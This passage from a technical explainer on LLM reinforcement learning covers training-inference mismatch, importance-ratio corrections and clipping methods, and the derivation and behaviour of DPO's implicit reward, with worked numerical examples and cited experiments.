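The probabilities computed during generation and training differ even when the parameters are identical. Developers generate responses with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with other software, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding error. Some developers also generate responses at lower numerical precision to save time. Researchers call the resulting difference training-inference mismatch.

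Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy as the generation software computes it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the same parameters in the training software, and $\pi_\theta$ the current policy. For the token at position $t$, the importance ratio then has two factors:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

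*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls the logarithm of the software factor the numerical discrepancy and the logarithm of the update factor the policy lag. Separating them requires one more forward pass, in which the training software scores the responses with the old parameters.

### The ratio for a whole response

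An average over one distribution can be rewritten as a weighted average over another. For the policy gradient,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[w\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $w = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. The gradient weight changes from $A$ to $wA$. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the ratio is a product too:

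$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \exp\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \mu(y \mid x)\big)$$

The correction is exact as long as the sampling policy can produce every response that the current policy can. But the token ratios are multiplied together, so small differences compound. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a product of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004.

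The token ratios in a response are rarely all above one or all below one, because the ratio averages exactly one under the sampling policy. A more realistic assumption is that each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The variance of one token's ratio is then 0.01, and the variance of the product over 1,000 independent tokens is $1.01^{1000} - 1$, again about 21,000. The typical response has a ratio of about 0.007, and the mean is one only because a few responses have enormous ratios. A batch of a few hundred responses will usually contain none of these, and when one does appear, it dominates the update.

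### Ratios that cover less of the response

Most methods accept some bias to reduce variance. PPO and GRPO weight each token only by its own ratio, $r_t$. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) weights every token by the geometric mean of the ratios in the response, $w^{1/T}$. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a prefix ratio, the product of the token ratios up to and including position $t$.

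A small example shows the bias. Suppose a response has two tokens, each either A or B, and only the response AA earns a reward of 1. The sampling policy chooses A with probability 0.5 at each position, and the current policy chooses it with probability 0.6. The true gradient on the logit of A is 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144 at each position. The sampling policy produces AA a quarter of the time, so the average estimate is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, multiplied by whichever ratio the method uses. The last column of the table covers the earlier case of 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.1 or 0.9.

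| Ratio applied to token $t$ | Gradient at the first and second token (true value 0.144) | Variance of the ratio over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100, 0.100 | 0 |
| Full sequence | 0.144, 0.144 | about 21,000 |
| Prefix | 0.120, 0.144 | 1.7 at token 100, 144 at token 500, about 21,000 at the end |
| Single token | 0.120, 0.120 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO), before averaging over tokens | 0.120, 0.120 | 0.00001 |

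Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the single-token ratio gives an unbiased gradient for a different objective. For each position, the current policy generates only the token at that position, and the sampling policy generates the tokens before and after it. A sufficiently small improvement in this objective also improves on the sampling policy, but not necessarily on the current policy, which may already be better than the sampling policy.

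GSPO's ratio depends on the average difference in log-probability per token, so opposite changes cancel. If the two tokens in a response have ratios of 2 and 0.5, GSPO gives both a ratio of 1. Averaging makes the ratio very stable, but weighting samples by it no longer converts an average under one policy into an average under the other.

The prefix ratio leaves out the later tokens because, given the prefix, their ratios average to one and add only noise. Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove that the prefix ratio gives an unbiased gradient when the advantage at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The example doesn't meet this condition because the reward depends on both tokens, so the first token's gradient is still too small. Their experiments don't meet it either, since they follow GRPO and give every token the advantage of the finished response.

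Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. With the smaller model, the prefix method averaged 51.4% on four competition benchmarks, against 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With the larger model, the averages were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%. However, they also widened the limits on the logarithm of the prefix ratio in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, because it varies more at later positions. The limits on the ratio itself went from about 0.98–1.05 at the first token to 0.78–1.65 at the hundredth. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, the larger model averaged 55.7%, so most of its gain over GSPO came from the wider limits at later tokens. Fixed limits clipped up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones.

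### Why the single-token ratio can be good enough

Zheng and colleagues explain why a token-level loss can work for a reward on the whole response. Write each ratio as $r_t = 1 + \delta_t$ and expand the product:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{s<t} \delta_s \delta_t + \dots$$

If the $\delta_t$ are small enough, the terms with two or more factors are negligible. The gradient of the full ratio is then close to the sum of the gradients of the token ratios:

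$$\nabla_\theta w \approx \sum_t \nabla_\theta \delta_t = \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_t = \sum_t r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying by the advantage gives the policy gradient with single-token ratios. The token-level loss is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level loss, and the approximation holds only when the numerical discrepancy and the policy lag are both small.

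How small $\delta_t$ must be depends on the length of the response, because the number of omitted pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the full product is 1.105 and the first-order value is 1.100. With $\delta_t = 0.01$, the product is about 21,000 and the first-order value is 11. The ratio can therefore be close to 1 at each token and still be far outside the range where the argument holds. Deviations of mixed sign partly cancel, so the first-order value is usually more accurate for real responses than in these examples.

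Zheng and colleagues tested the argument on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. They generated responses in 8-bit arithmetic and trained in 16-bit, which made the mismatch unusually large. They made one update per batch, so the ratio corrected only for the mismatch caused by the software. Training with the single-token ratio was stable and gave the best scores. Without the ratio, the policy's entropy fell sharply and training soon collapsed.

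### PPO clipping, case by case

When developers make several updates per batch, the policy lag grows with each one. PPO limits it by clipping. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest bound. Many implementations compute this ratio against $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and handle the software factor separately. Clipping then has no effect until the policy has moved.

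When the minimum is the unclipped term $rA$, the gradient is $rA\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient weight is $rA$. When the minimum is the clipped term and the ratio is outside the clipping range, the expression is constant and the gradient is zero. For example, take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of $+1$. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is the constant 1.2 and the token's gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.7, the terms are 0.7 and 0.8, so the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient weight is 0.7.

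A negative advantage reverses which term is smaller. With an advantage of $-1$ and a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped and clipped terms are −0.7 and −0.8. The minimum is the constant −0.8, so the gradient is zero. At a ratio of 1.3, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The unclipped term is now smaller, so the gradient is nonzero.

| Advantage | Ratio | Change in the token's probability so far | PPO gradient weight | CISPO gradient weight |
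|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | raised, as intended | 0 | +1.2 |
| +1 | 1.1 | slightly raised | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| +1 | 0.7 | lowered, against the advantage | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| −1 | 1.3 | raised, against the advantage | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 0.9 | slightly lowered | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| −1 | 0.7 | lowered, as intended | 0 | −0.8 |

PPO thus stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the direction of the advantage, but it does not pull the probability back. The probability can keep changing because updates to other tokens alter the same parameters. PPO also does not always bound the weight. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10, for example, the weight is −10.

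The same clipping range also affects rare and common tokens differently. With an upper bound of 1.2 on the ratio, a token that started at a probability of 0.01 gets no further gradient from a positive advantage once its probability passes 0.012. A token that started at 0.9 can never reach that bound, because its probability cannot exceed 1, which limits its ratio to 1.11.

Clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, keeps the gradient of every token. It clips the ratio, treats the result as a constant and multiplies it by the advantage and the token's log-probability:

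$$\mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\mathrm{clip}(r, 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\, A\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In CISPO, the gradient weight is the clipped ratio times the advantage. It is bounded, but it never becomes zero just because the policy has already moved. Zheng and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable. Their evidence is indirect because they ran their own algorithm without clipping, with ratios of up to 5, and did not train with CISPO.

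GSPO uses PPO's clipped objective with the geometric mean of the token probability ratios, so all tokens in a response keep or lose their gradient together. This mean varies so little that the clipping range must be much narrower than PPO's to have any effect.

### Where training-inference mismatch is largest

Clipping against $\pi_{\text{old}}$ does nothing about the software factor. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this factor by scoring about 12 million sampled tokens in both kinds of software with the same parameters. They compared a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, with a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model has a router at each layer that selects a few groups of parameters, called experts, for each token.

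The measure was the difference in log-odds, where the odds of a token with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. In the dense model, the difference exceeded 1 in either direction for 0.028% of tokens, and the largest value was 2.1. In the mixture-of-experts model, it exceeded 1 in either direction for 1.13% of tokens, and the largest value was 19.4.

Routing explains part of this gap. The choice of experts is all-or-nothing, so a rounding difference can switch a token to another expert and change everything computed afterwards. In a smaller sample of 6,000 positions, the two programs chose the same experts at all 24 layers for only 8%. Even where all the choices agreed, the mixture-of-experts model had about three times the dense model's spread in individual token log-probabilities. Yu and colleagues suggest that different expert choices earlier in the response could be responsible, but their measurements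 cannot confirm this.

A method called routing replay records which experts were active for each token and uses the same ones during training. One version replays the routes from the generation software, which reduces both the numerical discrepancy and the policy lag. Another replays the routes that the training software computes with the old parameters, which reduces only the lag. Both versions train a policy with imposed routes, although the deployed model will compute its own.

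### Truncating the ratio

Exact single-token ratios can still be too noisy on a mixture-of-experts model because a few are extremely large. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces each ratio above a cap $C$ with $C$. IcePop instead gives a token zero weight if its ratio falls outside a fixed range.

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap treats equal disagreements unequally. Let $p$ be a token's probability in the training software and $k$ the ratio of $p$ to its probability in the generation software. If the token's odds in the training software are $e^{d}$ times its odds in the generation software, then

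$$k = p + (1 - p)\, e^{d}$$

Suppose the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of ten. The ratio of their probabilities is then 8.2 for a token with $p = 0.2$, but only 1.09 for one with $p = 0.99$. A cap of 2 reduces the ratio for the less likely token and not for the more likely one, although the odds differ by the same factor in both cases.

Calibrated importance sampling puts the cap on $e^{d}$ instead. Limiting it to $1 + \lambda$ is the same as limiting the ratio to

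$$k \le 1 + \lambda(1 - p)$$

With the default $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 2.84 for the uncertain token and 1.023 for the confident one. The measurements support using one threshold for all tokens, because the typical size of $d$ varied by less than a factor of two across confidence levels. When $p$ is very close to one, the gap between the cap and one becomes smaller than the rounding error in the stored log-probabilities, so the code uses a minimum of 0.005 for $1-p$.

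Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap (TIS) | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
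| Zero weight outside a range (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated cap had the highest average on every model, but its lead over IcePop on the first two was only about half a point, similar to the variation between runs. On the first model, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated one, but accuracy fell to 8.9%. Raising small ratios as well as lowering large ones reduced accuracy to 6.0%. Small ratios contribute almost nothing to the variance, so raising them adds bias without a comparable reduction in variance.

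### Truncation and the baseline

With exact ratios, subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, just as it does on-policy. Han and Hu show that truncation, clipping and masking break this property.

Consider one prefix with two possible next tokens, A and B. The sampling policy gives A a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.4, so the ratios are 4 for A and 0.667 for B. If both tokens lead to a reward of 1, the expected push on A's logit should be zero, and with exact ratios it is:

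$$0.1 \times 4 \times 0.6 - 0.9 \times 0.667 \times 0.4 = 0.24 - 0.24 = 0$$

If a cap reduces A's ratio to 2, the first term becomes 0.12 and the total becomes −0.12. Training then lowers the probability of A even though A is no worse than B. If both rewards were −1, training would raise the probability of A.

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the unwanted push when the full-sequence ratio is truncated. The push is the average of the weighted gradients over all responses to the prompt. It is the same for every response in the group, so it cancels because the advantages sum to zero. It does not cancel when token ratios are truncated, because it then depends on the prefix. Correct and incorrect responses pass through different prefixes, and subtracting one average reward per prompt cannot correct for all of them.

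Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026, subtracts the unwanted push at each prefix. The score is the gradient of the log-probability. The method averages the weighted score over all possible next tokens and subtracts that average from the score of the sampled token. This is feasible because it needs only a sum over the vocabulary, whereas centering the score of a full response would need a sum over every possible response.

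Han and Hu therefore recommend score centering with truncated token ratios and consider it redundant when training uses full-sequence ratios and a group baseline. Once the scores are centered, any constant baseline gives an unbiased gradient for the token-level objective, even with one response per prompt. A poorly chosen constant can still make the estimate much noisier than the group average would. Their paper is theoretical and does not test how much the remaining bias matters in training.

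Li and colleagues show that without an importance ratio, the average score under the sampling policy equals the negative gradient of the KL divergence from the sampling policy to the current one. The resulting unwanted update moves the current policy toward the sampling policy at prefixes where the expected advantage is positive, and away from it where the expected advantage is negative, which increases the mismatch.

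### Do the corrections prevent collapse?

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several corrections by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a dense model, on about 13,000 mathematics problems with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Without correction, accuracy collapsed at around step 300, and the difference between the sequence log-probabilities in the two kinds of software rose sharply at about the same time. The corrections used token or full-sequence ratios and either truncated large values or gave them zero weight. Only token-level truncation kept training stable. Most of the others delayed the collapse, but the eventual fall was worse than with no correction.

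Zheng and colleagues found that token-level truncation alone did not keep training stable. They capped the token ratio at 5 in every run, but with two or four updates per batch, training still collapsed early if they left out either PPO-style clipping or routing replay. Replaying the training software's routes worked better at two updates per batch, but at four and eight, only replaying the generation software's routes kept training stable. With one update per batch, this replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve scores, probably because it changed the policy being trained.

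Differences between the two designs could explain the conflict. Zheng and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts model, generated responses at lower precision, and deliberately increased the number of updates per batch. A token-level cap limits the effect of extreme ratios but does not stop the policy from moving away from the responses or the router from choosing different experts.

*Beyond Precision* also suggests that the size of the updates matters more than the choice of correction. Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small but slowed learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore started at the original rate and halved it repeatedly after response length suddenly rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. This stabilised both the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. They conclude that mismatch depends on the parameter values reached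 during training, and is not just a fixed rounding error. Part of the rise in mismatch may come from the longer responses themselves, because their measure adds up differences over the whole response.

Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the rounding error. In their 40-step runs, the numerical discrepancy stayed about constant while the policy lag grew with the updates. Both findings may be right, because these runs ended long before the point where the other model collapsed. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. In one setting, the generation software used 8-bit parameters and received every update, while in the other it used 16-bit parameters and was never updated. On-policy training reached an accuracy of 46.5%.

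| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit generation | Accuracy with stale parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated token ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated token ratio and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering alone removed nearly all of the damage from low precision but much less of the damage from stale parameters. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. With stale parameters, a biased update moves the policy further from the sampling policy, which makes the next update more biased. The numerical discrepancy from low precision is constant, so it adds roughly the same bias to every update.

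The PPO result depends on which policy is used as the reference for the ratio. These runs used the policy at the start of each batch, so the ratio started every batch at one, however far the policy had already moved from the stale copy that generated the responses. Marek and Ryabinin had found that PPO could train on stale responses, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference in results to this choice of reference.

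They also identified when the truncated ratio stops working. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls toward one as a single weight dominates. On Qwen3-1.7B with stale parameters, the run with truncated ratios departed from on-policy training at step 11, when the effective sample size of the lag ratios fell below half of the number of samples. Their method combines score centering with clipping against the stale parameters, and sends new parameters to the generation software whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold. On the smaller model it reached 31.7%, no better than truncation with centering. On the larger model, sending new parameters prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent.

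## How does direct preference optimisation turn log-probabilities into a reward?

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it needs no responses from the current policy and no importance ratios. It also needs no separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy can replace the reward model's score.

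### From the optimal policy back to the reward

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty. This is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. DPO uses the same relation in the other direction and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

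The first term needs only two sequence log-probabilities, but the second contains the normalising constant $Z(x)$, also called the partition function, which is infeasible to compute.

However, the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

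The last step puts the trained policy in place of the unknown optimum and maximises the probability of the choices that people actually made. With $m$ for the margin, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the reward. Researchers call this quantity the implicit reward.

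The example with a poor, a fair and a good response shows the derivation in numbers. At $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios of the optimal policy are:

| Response | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Log-ratio | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.300 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| Good | 0.200 | 0.529 | +0.973 | 2 |

Each log-ratio is below the original reward by 1.027, which is $\log Z$. The gap between the good and the poor response is still 2, so the log-ratios and the rewards both predict that people pick the good response over the poor one 88% of the time.

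The log-ratios leave out only the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. Preference data cannot determine this level, and it does not affect the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove, under mild assumptions, that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that a log-ratio can express, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$.

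*DPO Unchained* (2025) shows that the cancellation also occurs when a strictly increasing function other than the logistic function maps the difference in rewards to the probability of a choice.

Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, even one that has learned nothing from preferences, so the implicit reward reflects what people want only to the extent that training has fitted it to their choices.

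### The gradient weight

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which gives the gradient weights stated earlier: $+\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the chosen response and $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. The magnitude of both weights is therefore close to $\beta$ when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, $\beta/2$ when the two rewards are equal, and close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher reward.

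Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B from the first example, the reference policy gives every token a probability of 0.65, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities under the policy | four of 0.7 | two of 0.6 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −1.427 | −1.022 |
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −1.723 | −0.862 |
| Log-ratio | +0.296 | −0.160 |
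| Implicit reward | +0.030 | −0.016 |
| Gradient weight | +0.049 | −0.049 |

The margin is 0.457 before rounding. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.0457) = 0.671$ and the weight is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.0457) = 0.049$. Both have hardly changed from their values at the start of training, 0.693 and 0.05. The weight falls to half its starting value only when the margin reaches 11, at which point the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of about 59,000.

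The policy still gives B a higher probability than A, 0.36 against 0.24. DPO nevertheless counts the pair as correctly ordered because it measures the change from the reference policy, which gave B 0.42 and A 0.18.

Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ can cause the model to degenerate, probably because a constant negative weight keeps lowering a rejected response's probability however small it already is.

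### What a preference pair leaves undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Halving both probabilities in the example gives 0.12 for A and 0.18 for B. The margin stays at 0.457, but the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

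*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. Both probabilities can rise above their reference values or fall towards zero and fit the preferences equally well. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that when both fall, probability moves to responses outside the dataset.

This may seem to contradict the derivation, where the optimal policy is unique. But the derivation recovers that policy only if the comparisons connect all the responses. In the three-response example, comparing good with fair and fair with poor is enough, because the probabilities must also sum to one. If the dataset compares only good with poor, the loss requires the good response to be 2.96 times as probable as the poor one and puts no constraint on the fair one. Both policies below satisfy this requirement exactly:

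| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | Average reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.025 | 0.900 | 0.075 | 1.05 | 0.84 |

The second policy has a lower reward and is further from the reference. Reinforcement learning would correct this policy, because it would often sample the fair response and incur the KL penalty each time, but DPO never computes a log-probability for a response outside its dataset. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation fails in DPO, and they replace it with a supervised loss on the data that trained the reference policy. In a real network, small updates and shared parameters also limit how far the policy moves, but the DPO loss does not guarantee this.

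The choice of reference policy also matters. In the original procedure, the reference policy generates both responses and people then compare them. Developers often use existing pairs generated by other models instead. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference policy, so that it could plausibly generate the responses in the dataset.

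*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives what the loss aims for in terms of the data. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the loss is stationary at

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The implicit reward then depends on the ratio of a response's frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. If the ratio is 2, the policy multiplies the response's reference probability by 2 at $\beta = 1$ and by 1,024 at $\beta = 0.1$, before normalising. The ratio is undefined for a response that occurs in neither set.

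### What beta means in DPO

In the derivation, $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it also depends on how consistently annotators choose. Let $\lambda$ be the KL coefficient and let $s$ be the scale of the noise in people's choices, so that the probability of a choice is $\sigma((r_c - r_r)/s)$. Substituting the log-ratios gives the DPO loss with

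$$\beta = \lambda / s$$

A KL coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same loss as a coefficient of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2. We cannot use the preferences to distinguish these cases, because doubling both the rewards and the noise does not change the probability of any choice. The usual derivation sets the noise scale $s$ to 1.

$\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so it affects how fast the policy moves. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. At the smallest values of $\beta$ the policy hardly moved, although under the usual interpretation a smaller $\beta$ should let it move further from the reference. The final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta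 = 0.01$.

His explanation is that training effectively stops once the gradient weight falls below some threshold $\tau$. Solving $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives the margin at which this happens:

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

He estimates the threshold $\tau$ at about 0.0006. At $\beta = 0.001$, the weight starts at 0.0005, which is already below $\tau$, so no training takes place. The predicted margins are 424 at $\beta = 0.002$, 275 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 51 at $\beta = 0.1$. He fitted $\tau$ to the same experiments, so their agreement with the formula is only a weak test of it.

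The practical effect is probably smaller in most training runs, because adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradients and offset much of the dependence on $\beta$. Retuning the learning rate also partly compensates. Kruzhilov still saw training degrade under AdamW at very small values of $\beta$. He objects to reading $\beta$ as a simple control on the distance from the reference policy, but does not claim that the optimum changes.

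It also means developers cannot compare losses across values of $\beta$. A margin of 0.457 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 4.57 at $\beta = 0.01$ both give a loss of 0.671. Some of his runs had almost identical loss curves even though their KL divergences differed several-fold.

### A reward for each token

The sequence log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the implicit reward is too. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what each term means. They treat generation as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each token can earn a reward. They model people's choices by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the total reward of each response.

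Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state, the highest expected future reward from there on, after subtracting the KL penalty. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A token's log-ratio thus reflects the token's own reward and how much the token improves or worsens the prospects for the rest of the response. In the sum over the response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V(s_0)$. $V(s_0)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels between two responses to the same prompt, which again gives the DPO loss.

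For example, take responses of two tokens, each A or B, where the reference policy gives both tokens a probability of 0.5. Only AA earns a reward of 1, paid when the response is complete. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy has these log-ratios:

| Response | Reward | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 |
| AB | 0 | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
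| BA or BB | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

The first A has a positive log-ratio, although it receives no reward, because the reward is still possible after it. In AB, the second token has the large negative log-ratio because it makes the reward impossible. Giving part of the reward for the first A and taking it back if B follows would produce the same policy, so the log-ratios cannot show which words the annotators cared about.

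The derivation requires both responses to start from the same prompt and finish with an end-of-response token. A response cut off at a length limit leaves an extra value term that doesn't cancel. The chosen token must also fully determine the next state, which is true within a single reply but not when a user or a software tool adds text between the model's tokens.

The policy is a softmax of the logits, so the logits multiplied by $\beta$ equal the total future reward expected after each token, up to a constant at each state. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the Q-function. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) note that any language model is an optimal Q-function for some reward. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) extend the interpretation to supervised fine-tuning, which they derive as another way of learning an implicit reward. Because the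 interpretation applies so widely, only experiments can establish whether DPO gives credit to the right tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. The result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and based on a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

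*Se-DPO* (2026) gives a reason for caution about token rankings taken early in training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward gradually approached the final ranking, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. In a separate run that learned its own token weights, the overlap between the early and final top fifths was 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

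The token-level account also implies that searching for more probable responses should find better ones, because the most probable response under the optimal policy is the one with the highest sum of its reward and $\beta$ times its reference log-probability. On 256 held-out posts, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to over-optimising an imperfect reward. The experiment tested only DPO models, so it does not show whether the same search would have improved the reference policy as much.

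### Objections to the derivation

The partition function is a sum over infinitely many responses if their length has no limit. In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi (2024) argues that this sum may not exist unless responses have a maximum length or the reward decays with length. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.01 probability of ending its response after each token, and the reward rises by $c$ per token. The sum is finite only if $0.99\, e^{c/\beta} < 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a rise of just over 0.001 per token makes it infinite. Such rewards are plausible, since Malladi cites evidence that some reward models' scores grow linearly with length.

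If $Z(x)$ is infinite, the RLHF objective has no maximum, so the problem is not specific to DPO. But DPO never computes $Z(x)$, so an infinite value would go undetected. Either a limit on response length or an upper bound on the reward removes the problem.

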